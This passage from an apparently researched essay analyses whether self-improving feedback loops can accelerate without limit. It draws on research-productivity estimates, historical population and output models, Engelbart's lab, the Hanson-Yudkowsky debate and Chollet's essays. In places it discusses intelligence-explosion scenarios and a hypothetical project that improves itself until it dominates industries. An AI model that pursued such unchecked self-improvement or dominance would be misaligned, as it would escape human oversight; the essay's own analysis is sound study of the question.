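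Uncounted inputs usually bias the estimate in the other direction. Progress in a field may depend on tools and on discoveries in neighboring fields, and if those were improving, the field's own researchers get credit for the resulting progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, but it fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out whose research to count. They dropped this case and others like it, so the fields they reported are those where inputs were easiest to identify.

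Software has the same problem, because programmers need computing power to run experiments. Suppose that a program's efficiency grows by 40 percent a year, the number of programmers by 20 percent and the computing power they use by 60 percent. Counting only the programmers gives an r of 2, and counting only the computing power gives 0.67. If both matter equally, total input grows by about 40 percent and r is 1. The same data can therefore put r above, at or below the threshold, depending on how the inputs are weighted.

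A field's boundary is often unclear. Erdil and colleagues point out that the input for chess programs could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from almost nothing, and this faster growth in input gives a much lower r.

Erdil and colleagues found that the data are usually not enough to identify the right input, which should be the one that predicts progress best. An input should at least predict progress better than assuming λ = 0, which means that research effort has no effect, but often no available measure of effort does. Research presumably does matter in these fields, but the data series are too short and noisy to show how much.

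Erdil and colleagues' record of Stockfish, a free chess program, illustrates the difficulty. It measures how much less computing the program needed for the same strength of play between 2013 and 2024. The curve drifts upward with small wobbles, then jumps in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Anyone estimating r has to decide whether such jumps are a normal part of progress, and one jump in 11 years is very little evidence. Erdil and colleagues' preferred methods treat progress as a random process with drift, wobbles and jumps. This gives a more realistic range of uncertainty, but it doesn't make up for the short record. When data are scarce, they recommend combining the data with explicit prior assumptions, so the result depends partly on those assumptions.

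Errors in estimating r matter most when r is near the threshold of 1. If the estimate is 5, the true value could be half that and still be above 1. But if a technology improves by 50 percent a year and its inputs grow by between 45 and 55 percent, r is between about 0.9 and 1.1, and the two ends of that range lead to opposite long-run outcomes. Ord notes that intelligence explosions in general are extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and that the available measurements of intelligence are rough.

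The loop gain is even more uncertain than r, because it also depends on an estimate of f. If r is between 2.5 and 7.5 and f is between 15 and 30 percent, the gain could be anything from about 0.4 to more than 2.

### Measurements made partway up

Even a precise measurement of a loop's strength would apply only to the levels of A that the loop has already reached. Ord therefore warns that we cannot tell from local measurements whether an explosion is under way unless we make strong assumptions about higher levels of A.

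Consider two loops that both start at A = 1, grow by 10 percent a year at first and follow the power-law equation with p = 1.5. Both reach 100 after 18 years, and measurements from those years can't distinguish them. The first loop keeps p = 1.5 and becomes infinite in year 20. In the second, the easy improvements run out at 100 and p drops to 0.5, so it reaches 400 in year 20 and about 12,000 in year 38.

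The reverse can also happen. The chip industry's loop gain was low because people did most of the research, but if computers took over more of that work, the gain would rise even if the returns to research effort didn't change. A long record of ordinary growth is therefore good evidence about the loop that produced it, but weaker evidence about a loop with a much larger f. We also can't tell from that record where bottlenecks would start to reduce f.

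The condition for a stepwise loop also covers all future turns, so measuring one turn precisely isn't enough to show that the loop meets it. Ord suggests looking at other evidence, such as how quickly and how far the generation time could still fall. An engineer can estimate the shortest possible time to build a chip factory without knowing what the chips will be able to do. Ord thinks these limits on measurement matter for companies that set their own safety tests and for governments that want to regulate.

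### What the scale does to the answer

The choice of scale can change r as much as any error in the data. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are logarithms of playing strength. Suppose a program rated around 2,500 gains 50 points a year, while the number of people working on such programs grows by 5 percent a year. The program improves by 2 percent a year on the Elo scale, which makes r 0.4, but by 33 percent a year on the underlying scale of strength, which makes r nearly 6.

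Erdil and colleagues offer a rule for choosing how to measure A. The standard model suits a measure that eventually grows exponentially when effort does. If a quantity rises linearly while effort grows exponentially, the exponential of that quantity is therefore probably a better measure of A than the quantity itself. This favours playing strength over Elo.

The rule still allows more than one choice of quantity, because if A grows exponentially then so does A². Switching from A to A² doubles r but doesn't strengthen the loop. Let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when the chosen quantity rises by 1 percent. Switching to A² halves f, so f × r stays the same. Judging a loop's strength therefore requires estimates of both r and f for the same quantity. For chips, an r of 5 refers to doublings in the number of transistors. The simple threshold of a fifth of the work assumes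 that computers with twice as many transistors do twice as much research. If the research they do rises only with the square root of the transistor count, the threshold doubles to two-fifths.

Ord's example of the time between failures shows how a measure can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a machine fails ten times in every 1,000 hours, and its makers remove one of those ten failures each year, the average time between failures starts at 100 hours and reaches 200 after five years, 1,000 after nine and infinity after ten. If the makers work steadily through each year, the time between failures follows the power-law equation with p = 2 and looks like an explosion on a graph, while the failure rate falls in a straight line to zero.

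Ord puts time horizons in much the same category. A time horizon measures the length of task an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. He doubts that the generation time would fall as either measure rose to infinity, because a machine can become more reliable without working any faster.

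## The loop between population and ideas

The loop between population and ideas has the longest record of any proposed loop. More people have more ideas, some of those ideas improve farming or tools, and better farming and tools feed more people. For most of history this happened without computers, so population records may show whether a loop has ever accelerated by itself without their help.

### From more people to faster growth

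The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived what such a loop should do. His first assumption is that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Let P be population and h the inventiveness of each person. In the simplest version,

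growth rate of A = hP

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population expands until food runs short. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less, and output is A × P^α with α below 1. People multiply when output per head is above subsistence and die back when it is below. Population therefore keeps rising until output per head is back at subsistence, which happens when P^(1−α) has risen as much as A. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

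growth rate of P = hP/(1−α)

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the power-law equation with an exponent of 2, and economists call its solution hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so population becomes infinite at a definite date.

In this version ideas never get harder to find. With the λ and β of the standard research model, population grows at a rate proportional to P^(λ−β(1−α)), which rises if r/(1−α) is above 1. The factor 1/(1−α) takes the place of f, because it is the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent. With α at 2/3, f is 3, so r needs to be only a third for growth to accelerate. (If we measured technology by the number of people it can feed, f would be 1 and r would be three times as high, which gives the same gain.)

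Kremer's figures for modern rich economies are 2 percent productivity growth and 1 percent population growth, which make r equal to 2 and the gain 6. Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States imply an r of about 0.3, which makes the gain about 1. The estimates differ mainly because Kremer counts the whole population as potential inventors, while Bloom and colleagues count research staff, whose numbers grew much faster. Both estimates come from modern economies, so the strength of the loop in farming societies has to be judged from data on those societies.

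### How well the data fit

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population since 1 million BC. The last column below shows what the growth rate would be if it were exactly proportional to population, using his fitted slope of 0.524 percentage points per billion people.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth on the fitted line (% a year) |
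|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Across all 37 periods, population accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The twentieth century's growth rates are so much higher than the others that they dominate this result, and the figure fell to 62 percent when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. Still, he argues that growth was speeding up long before industrialization. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600.

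Technology spreads between countries, so the population that matters in the model is everyone in contact, not just the people of one country. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. So the poverty of populous countries such as China and India for much of the modern period need not count against the model.

A better test compares regions that had no contact. Around 10,000 BC, the melting ice caps raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By about 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Their technology ranked in the same order, with Tasmania's below Australia's. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000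 years after the sea cut the island off.

Kremer calculates that if population had no effect, the four inhabited regions would have only a one in 24 chance of falling into this order. That calculation assumes a larger area brings no other advantages, but a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, and four regions are too few to separate the two explanations. The model also gets the size of the differences wrong. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

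### Lost skills in Tasmania

If ideas depend on people, a small enough population should lose some of them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argues that this happened in Tasmania. At one site, people 7,000 years ago left three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was 15 to one, and about 3,500 years ago the bone tools disappeared. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

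In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount a, but the results vary with a spread b, so a few learners surpass their teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The shortfall is the same in any population, but the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Skill rises only if N exceeds e^(a/b − 0.577). A skill with a/b = 7 needs about 620 learners, and a harder one with a/b = 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800, so the islanders would have kept the first skill and slowly lost the second. This fits the archaeological record, which shows that simple stone tools improved a little while bone tools vanished.

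Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians gave up things that weren't worth making in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food, kept their nets, bows and bone tools. They were more numerous than the Tasmanians and in contact with larger groups to the north. One of his examples, that the Tasmanians stopped catching fish, is doubtful because the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

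The main objection concerns who copies whom. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, 2016) report that population size has no effect on skill if children learn only from a parent of the same sex, or if people copy whatever is most common. Studies of small societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching. Henrich had allowed for learning from parents and found that the threshold does not change as long as learners sometimes copy the most skilled person. But Vaesen and colleagues see no evidence that any ancient population did so. They add that people who lose their best net-maker can practise more or accept a smaller catch instead of abandoning nets. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), the Tasmanian record also contradicts the model's predictions.

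Even if Henrich is right that the sea reduced the number of learners in Tasmania and that skills were lost as a result, this shows only half of the loop, running in reverse. To complete it, the loss of skills would have had to reduce the population further. That may have happened on Flinders Island, but nobody knows what killed its people.

### Infinity on a Friday

Three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had fitted a hyperbolic curve to population long before Kremer. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that most animals compete with one another for food, but people can communicate and join forces against nature. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found

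population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 percent. In the formula, population reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Since the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the time left until that date halves. Kremer presumes that von Foerster and his colleagues chose the date in jest, but their call for smaller families was serious. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as the latest to "cry extinction of the human race".

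For decades the forecast did well. The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an update in 1987 under the title *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In 1994, about halfway from the paper to the date, population was still ahead of the curve, according to the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). The formula predicted growth of 2.1 percent by 1980, 3 percent by 1994 and 9 percent by 2016. Population stayed above the forecast into the 1990s only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in the middle of the century. Comparing growth rates could therefore have revealed the forecast's failure more than ten years before comparing population totals did.

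The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date passed in November 2026. The formula had predicted that number for 2004, and 179 billion for November 2025.

### What broke the loop

As people became richer, they had fewer children, even though they had not run out of food or ideas. Demographers call this the demographic transition.

Kremer's fuller model includes this change. Income stays at subsistence only if population keeps up with technology, and population can grow only so fast. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person rises. Rising income at first increases the number of surviving children people have, but above some level it reduces that number, perhaps because higher wages make time spent on children more expensive, or because parents prefer to educate a few children well. In this model, the acceleration therefore ends itself by raising incomes enough to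 slow population growth.

While people lived near subsistence, f was about 3, meaning that 1 percent better technology led to about 3 percent more potential inventors. It falls to zero when better technology brings no extra people, and becomes negative when higher incomes reduce the number of births. The loop gain therefore collapses even if r has not fallen.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses the same reasoning to explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) also uses the transition to reconcile 10,000 years of accelerating world output with 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. Ideas kept coming during those 150 years partly because countries moved a larger share of their people into research. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't keep rising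 forever.

The population would have fallen below the curve even if families had stayed large. From 2000 onwards, the curve required the population to double within 13 and a half years, or grow by more than 5 percent a year. No country has ever grown that fast through births alone. Children also need many years to grow up before they can have ideas or children of their own, so the loop has a minimum generation time and the population could never have become infinite.

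### World output as one curve

Output kept accelerating for longer than population did. Roodman's output series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model in which output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks such as plagues and wars can disrupt this pattern for a long time.

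Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. Instead, the fitted model predicts it in 2047, give or take 16 years, with one chance in 10^69 of avoiding it. Those odds assume that the model has the right form, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt that. He repeatedly fitted the model to data from before a certain date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range each time, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth sped up more in the nineteenth century than earlier history would suggest, and it has been slower than predicted in recent decades.

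The difference is clearer in growth rates. On the curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output grows by about 6 percent a year in 2019. Actual output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7 percent a year. Its level was still close to the curve, as population had been in 1994.

Roodman uses an example to show why technology has to be part of the loop. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles everything except technology in each generation, output also doubles each generation. If technology doubles too, output rises from 1 to 4 in the first generation. The next round of investment is four times as large, so each input goes from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36, nine times its previous level.

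The acceleration can disappear if an important input grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, as labour has more or less done since the demographic transition. Depletion of natural resources could also stop the growth. When Roodman added a finite stock of resources to the same kind of model, it produced an explosion followed by a collapse.

### World output as a series of steps

Growth can accelerate over a long period without a single loop driving it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the past two million years as three periods of steady exponential growth. World output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In the industrial mode, which is still taking over, it doubles every 6.3 years. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But the model has eight adjustable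 parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so the model should fit better.

On this account, growth speeds up only when a new way of producing things outgrows the old one. Between these shifts, a larger economy does not grow faster. A new way of producing things may need a minimum population or level of technology before it can start. Farming, for example, could have begun as a small sector with a faster growth rate, which became the world's growth rate once farmers outnumbered hunters.

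Each mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were similar, output would double about every one or two weeks. In another version of the abstract, Hanson says this evidence only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. The pattern rests on two jumps, or three if we count an earlier period in which animal brains grew, so caution is sensible. The pattern also doesn't show what would cause the next jump.

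### How good is the early data?

Both descriptions depend on figures that may be little better than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the data up to 1700, he estimated that the growth rate varied with population raised to a power between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, but any power above zero would mean that the growth rate rose as population grew.

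Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Farming societies relied on muscle, wood and wind, most people could not read, and organised research hardly existed. Several of these conditions changed within a few centuries.

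In the discussion under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses simple arithmetic to defend the view that growth accelerated over a long period. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But he accepts that the argument depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

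Christiano also argues that growth sped up continuously after 1500, where the data are best, and that explaining history with separate steps requires more assumptions. Garfinkel replies that even those figures are rough for most of the world, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a boost that may not happen again. They largely agree about how bad the early data are, but disagree about which explanation to prefer when the data are too poor to settle the question. Garfinkel considers both at least comparably plausible.

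### What this says about other loops

If Kremer is right, the loop between population and ideas passed the strict test for a self-sustaining loop, because the growth rate rose even though land was fixed and almost all the inventors came from within the population. But growth was extremely slow at first. At the growth rate of 10,000 BC, population needed about 15,000 years to double. Growth also stopped accelerating long before it produced anything like an intelligence explosion, so the loop would be a counterexample to the claim that every self-sustaining loop leads to one. If Garfinkel is right, history contains no clear case of this loop accelerating by itself for thousands of years, and the claim loses its best historical support.

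Neither reading rules out faster growth in the future. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if the modern economy is a new growth mode, there could be another after it. But we can't estimate the returns to research in chips or software from fits to past population or output, because those fields have their own researchers and difficulties.

The way this loop broke is more useful for judging other loops than its growth curve is. It broke because more output stopped producing more researchers, not because ideas suddenly ran short. In 1960 richer countries already tended to have smaller families, and that fact was a better guide to the population of 2026 than two thousand years of population estimates. Machines could restore the link between output and researchers, but other loops also have links that depend on people's choices. A discovery that makes a laboratory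 rich speeds up the next discovery only if somebody spends the money on research.

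## Science and thinking tools as self-improving systems

In rich countries, extra output no longer leads people to have more children, but a fixed number of people can still do more research if they have better tools for thinking. Writing, mathematical notation and computers helped people to think, and some of those people invented further tools. Few of them were trying to start a feedback loop, but in the early 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to start one.

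### Tools for building better tools

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in California, began from the idea that people already think with the help of the language, methods and tools they have learned to use, such as pencils and filing cabinets, and would solve far fewer problems without them. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*, he treated the person and these aids as one system whose parts have to develop together. He wanted to redesign the system around the computer, and saw no need to wait until scientists understood the brain.

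Engelbart's 1962 plan recommended starting with computer programmers. A group of four to six people would build tools for programming, and since programming was their job, each good tool would speed up work on the next. He wanted rough versions quickly so that the group could start using them. If nobody was obviously working faster after a year or so, the group should take a more scientific approach. Engelbart expected better ways of handling symbols to give people better concepts, which they could use to devise still better ways of handling symbols. Most people, he wrote, pictured only a single gain from computers.

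Engelbart (2003) described three levels of activity, A, B and C, in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*. In a car factory, A is building cars, B is redesigning the assembly line, and C is finding better ways to test new designs for the line. He thought the returns to B-level work eventually diminish, while C-level work produces "a kind of compound return".

Stacking levels like this doesn't create a loop. Suppose a fixed C-level staff makes the B-level engineers a little more effective each year, so that the factory's output rises by 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. If output starts at 100, its growth rate climbs from 1 percent to about 7 percent in the fourteenth year, then falls to 2 percent by the hundredth. To sustain the growth rate, the results have to feed back into the top level. Engelbart included this step, which he called bootstrapping, in which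 what people learn at the C level also improves their own C-level work. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Engelbart's Law* states the aim as doubling an organisation's "Collective IQ" again and again, "faster and faster", which would be super-exponential growth.

### What the laboratory built and what became of it

By 1969 Engelbart had a team of about 30 people and a working system called NLS (oN-Line System). They had shown it to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in December 1968. The audience saw the first computer mouse to appear in public, along with linked documents and video conferencing. One former colleague recalls in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) that the demonstration "sent chills down your spine". The team also used NLS for its own work, including building and documenting NLS. The laboratory became the second site on the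 ARPANET, the military-funded network that preceded the internet, and its shared electronic journal collected more than 30,000 entries in five years.

The next round of the loop was supposed to bring in outside users. Engelbart volunteered to run the ARPANET's information centre because he hoped that the network's users would adopt NLS. Bardini and Friedewald show that many of them mainly wanted a library, and that simpler mail programs met their other needs. In 1973 Richard Watson, who worked at the laboratory, wrote that it often saw network users' needs in terms of what NLS could do. This is a risk of bootstrapping in general, because people who test tools on themselves learn what helps toolmakers, and other users may want something else.

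Several of the engineers who built NLS left for Xerox's new research centre in 1970 and 1971. Those who stayed argued about Engelbart's leadership and about whether the laboratory was there to do research or provide a service. The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Engelbart then worked for the computer company Tymshare, according to the guide to his papers at the Online Archive of California.

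In 2003 Engelbart still thought that the substantial benefits had yet to come. He blamed a market that valued ease of use above performance, and compared most software to a tricycle, which is easy to ride at once but never becomes a bicycle. *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999) gives another reason. Engineers can build gadgets faster than people can absorb them, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to improve the habits, skills and procedures that make gadgets useful, so the human side is the bottleneck.

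### A toolmaker that might have outrun the world

In November 2008, Hanson asked why Engelbart's team had not taken over the world, though Engelbart had never suggested that it might. Hanson was questioning the idea that a small AI project could improve itself until it overtook everyone else, and he wanted a real case for comparison. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the resulting posts.

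Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and works only on making its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He thinks such bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

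Engelbart came closest to trying this. He understood very early what computers could do for thinking, and he had a skilled team that used its own tools. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He asks why UberTool's plan would be reasonable for an AI if it is unreasonable for UberTool.

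Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". He illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. If someone runs the compiler on itself and it becomes 20 percent faster, it can then search for more improvements in the same time. It might find another 4 percent, then 0.8 percent, and so on. With this gain of 0.2, each improvement is a fifth of the previous one, so the total approaches 25 percent.

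Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's tools were much like the compiler. Cutting and pasting text is far easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, which the brain does out of sight. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work tenfold, an improvement he expected to be 20 percent would be only 2 percent. If a laboratory creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own people 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky adds that things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

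Hanson objects that Yudkowsky's figure of 10 percent is too low, since modern computers surely raise office workers' productivity by more than that. Yudkowsky answers that only reinvestable improvements count, meaning those that help people make better tools. Hanson also asks why only changes to the mind's architecture should count as recursive, when earlier innovations gave people new things to improve too.

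### Applying the test to Engelbart

Hanson and Yudkowsky both attribute Engelbart's failure mainly to a small f, the share of the research that the loop itself supplies. Hanson says the rest consisted of small insights from outside the laboratory, while Yudkowsky counts both outside progress and all the thinking that the tools did not affect.

Suppose the tools help with a tenth of the thinking that goes into better tools, and the laboratory makes 1 percent of the progress it depends on. Then f is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Even with returns to research effort of 5, as economists have estimated for computer chips, the loop gain is only 0.005. If the laboratory gives its tools to everyone in the field, f rises to 0.1 and the gain to 0.5, enough to nearly double the field's long-run growth. By keeping its tools secret, UberTool would therefore reduce its own loop gain a hundredfold. Engelbart's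 ideas did spread, and Yudkowsky remarks that computer mice came into use around the world, as part of ordinary economic growth.

The test also answers Hanson's question about mental architecture, because f × r doesn't depend on whether an improvement changes a brain, a notation or a machine. If a tool could take over the creative part of research, f would rise even if nobody's brain changed. Yudkowsky is right that Engelbart's tools left most of the work to the brain, but other tools might not, so it doesn't follow that only a rebuilt brain could close the loop.

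A high f does not guarantee success either. Yudkowsky's example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb, and it could revise those rules as well as the rules for revising them, which made it more recursive than Engelbart's laboratory. It designed fleets that won a championship in the war game Traveller, although it had never played against a human before. But its improvements produced too few further improvements, and its progress stalled even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, while Hanson prefers Lenat's own theory.

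Engelbart's laboratory is weak evidence about thinking tools in general, because it is a single case and disputes with its sponsor and among its staff contributed to its end. The Doug Engelbart Institute credits much of the laboratory's unusual output to everyone's use of the new tools, but there was no similar team without them for comparison. The tools helped to produce better tools, but the money to pay the staff had to come from outside. The case shows that a loop can lose an outside input before anyone finds out how strong the loop is.

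### Chollet's model of science

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science as a whole already has everything an intelligence explosion should need, since each discovery gives later researchers better understanding and better tools. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years, while computers became vastly faster. Yet progress looks roughly linear to him. Physicists in 1990 did not understand physics 50 times better than physicists in 1940 did, and the advances of those 50 years may have been slightly smaller than those of the 50 years before.

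He attributes this to early researchers in a field taking the best discoveries. In his simulation, a field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each spends up to 100 points of effort on the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

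Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, and that growing resources cancel this out to give linear progress. An exponential decline would reduce impact by the same percentage each time, but his figures fall by 61 percent and then 21 percent. A short calculation for a pool like his suggests instead that total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort until about two-thirds of the available impact is gone.

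| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Square-root rule | Exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| Third | 246 | 260 | 120 |

Under the square-root rule, doubling cumulative effort multiplies total impact by about 1.4, so r is 0.5. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the pool runs low. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why science would progress linearly, but it does support Chollet's other conclusion, that a self-improving AI would not explode. An AI that did all its own research, and whose ability was proportional to what it had already discovered, would have a loop gain of 0.5, so it would progress linearly until the pool ran low.

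Chollet is more pessimistic in his separate model of such an AI. In it, each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but each also has less impact than the last by a constant factor. If each discovery has 20 percent less impact than the one before, for example, their total impact can never exceed five times that of the first. The AI's knowledge and speed therefore level off, and because its discoveries keep shrinking, its progress approaches zero. He allows that the AI might progress exponentially for a while if there were enough big discoveries to make, and that exponentially growing resources could keep its progress linear.

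Both models add the impacts of separate discoveries together. When researchers also pursue the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, doubling the effort can at most double the total impact, so r can't exceed 1 whatever random numbers the simulation uses. The effects of many improvements to research tools multiply instead. Ten discoveries that each make research 20 percent faster make it about six times as fast if their effects multiply, but only three times as fast if they add. If the impacts in Chollet's pool multiplied and the pool were large enough, a closed loop would start to accelerate once research had become about three times as fast, and would keep accelerating until the pool ran low.

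Chollet anticipates the objection that new fields refill the pool. The transistor, for instance, created the field of what to do with transistors. He replies that new fields come from a finite pool of their own and also get harder to find. That may be true, but he used random numbers in his model because he had no data, and he invites readers to test it.

### Does linear progress refute an explosion?

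Chollet returned to the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that human problem-solving ability lies mainly in shared tools and culture, which have been improving themselves for a long time, so better brains would not fundamentally change the process. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Communication also gets harder as the number of parts grows, and scientists need longer training as knowledge accumulates. He claimed that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor.

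Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. He answered the last claim by pointing out that world output has grown exponentially, so every input the economy needs must have either kept up or become unnecessary. This is a good answer to Chollet's general claim, although a growing population contributed to that growth.

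Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames human institutions, which he expects a single unified AI to avoid, and human brains, which can't hold everything and can't copy what they know into the next generation. Humans developed their skill at Go over centuries, but the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to teach itself to play far better than any human. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while a physicist may wait years for an accelerator.

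Whether scientific progress looks linear also depends on how it is measured. If physicists measure a constant ten times more precisely every decade, their precision grows exponentially, but the number of decimal places they know grows linearly. Chollet's claim about physics concerns how much people understand, which has no agreed unit. Economists who measure improvements in chips or crops as percentages find that steady growth has taken more and more researchers. This supports Chollet's claim that science relies on growing resources, but not his claim that its results are linear.

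This dispute doesn't affect the loop gain, which depends only on how much research ability rises when cumulative research effort doubles. Linear progress in physics would be enough for an explosion if each step made all research twice as fast, but even a thousandfold gain in precision would create no loop if it made research no faster. Chollet's evidence is about how important discoveries are, not how much they speed up later ones.

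Chollet's evidence about science also doesn't establish his conclusion about AI. Better physics doesn't produce more physicists. They come from the general population and public budgets fund them, so f has been low however high r may be. A loop that supplies its own researchers could progress quickly even though science has progressed slowly. Chollet's prediction that science will slow down if its resources stop growing is better supported, because it doesn't involve a change in f.

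Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, progress might be 50 times as fast. He guesses that a thousandfold increase in processor speed alone would make it at most five times as fast. The first guess implies that thinking 1 percent faster speeds up progress by about 0.57 percent. If that relation held throughout, a loop that only raised thinking speed would accelerate as long as β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, was below 0.57. The estimates of β from economic data were about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the American economy, so such a loop would explode under the chip estimate and fizzle under the estimate for the whole economy.

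### Who has to prove what

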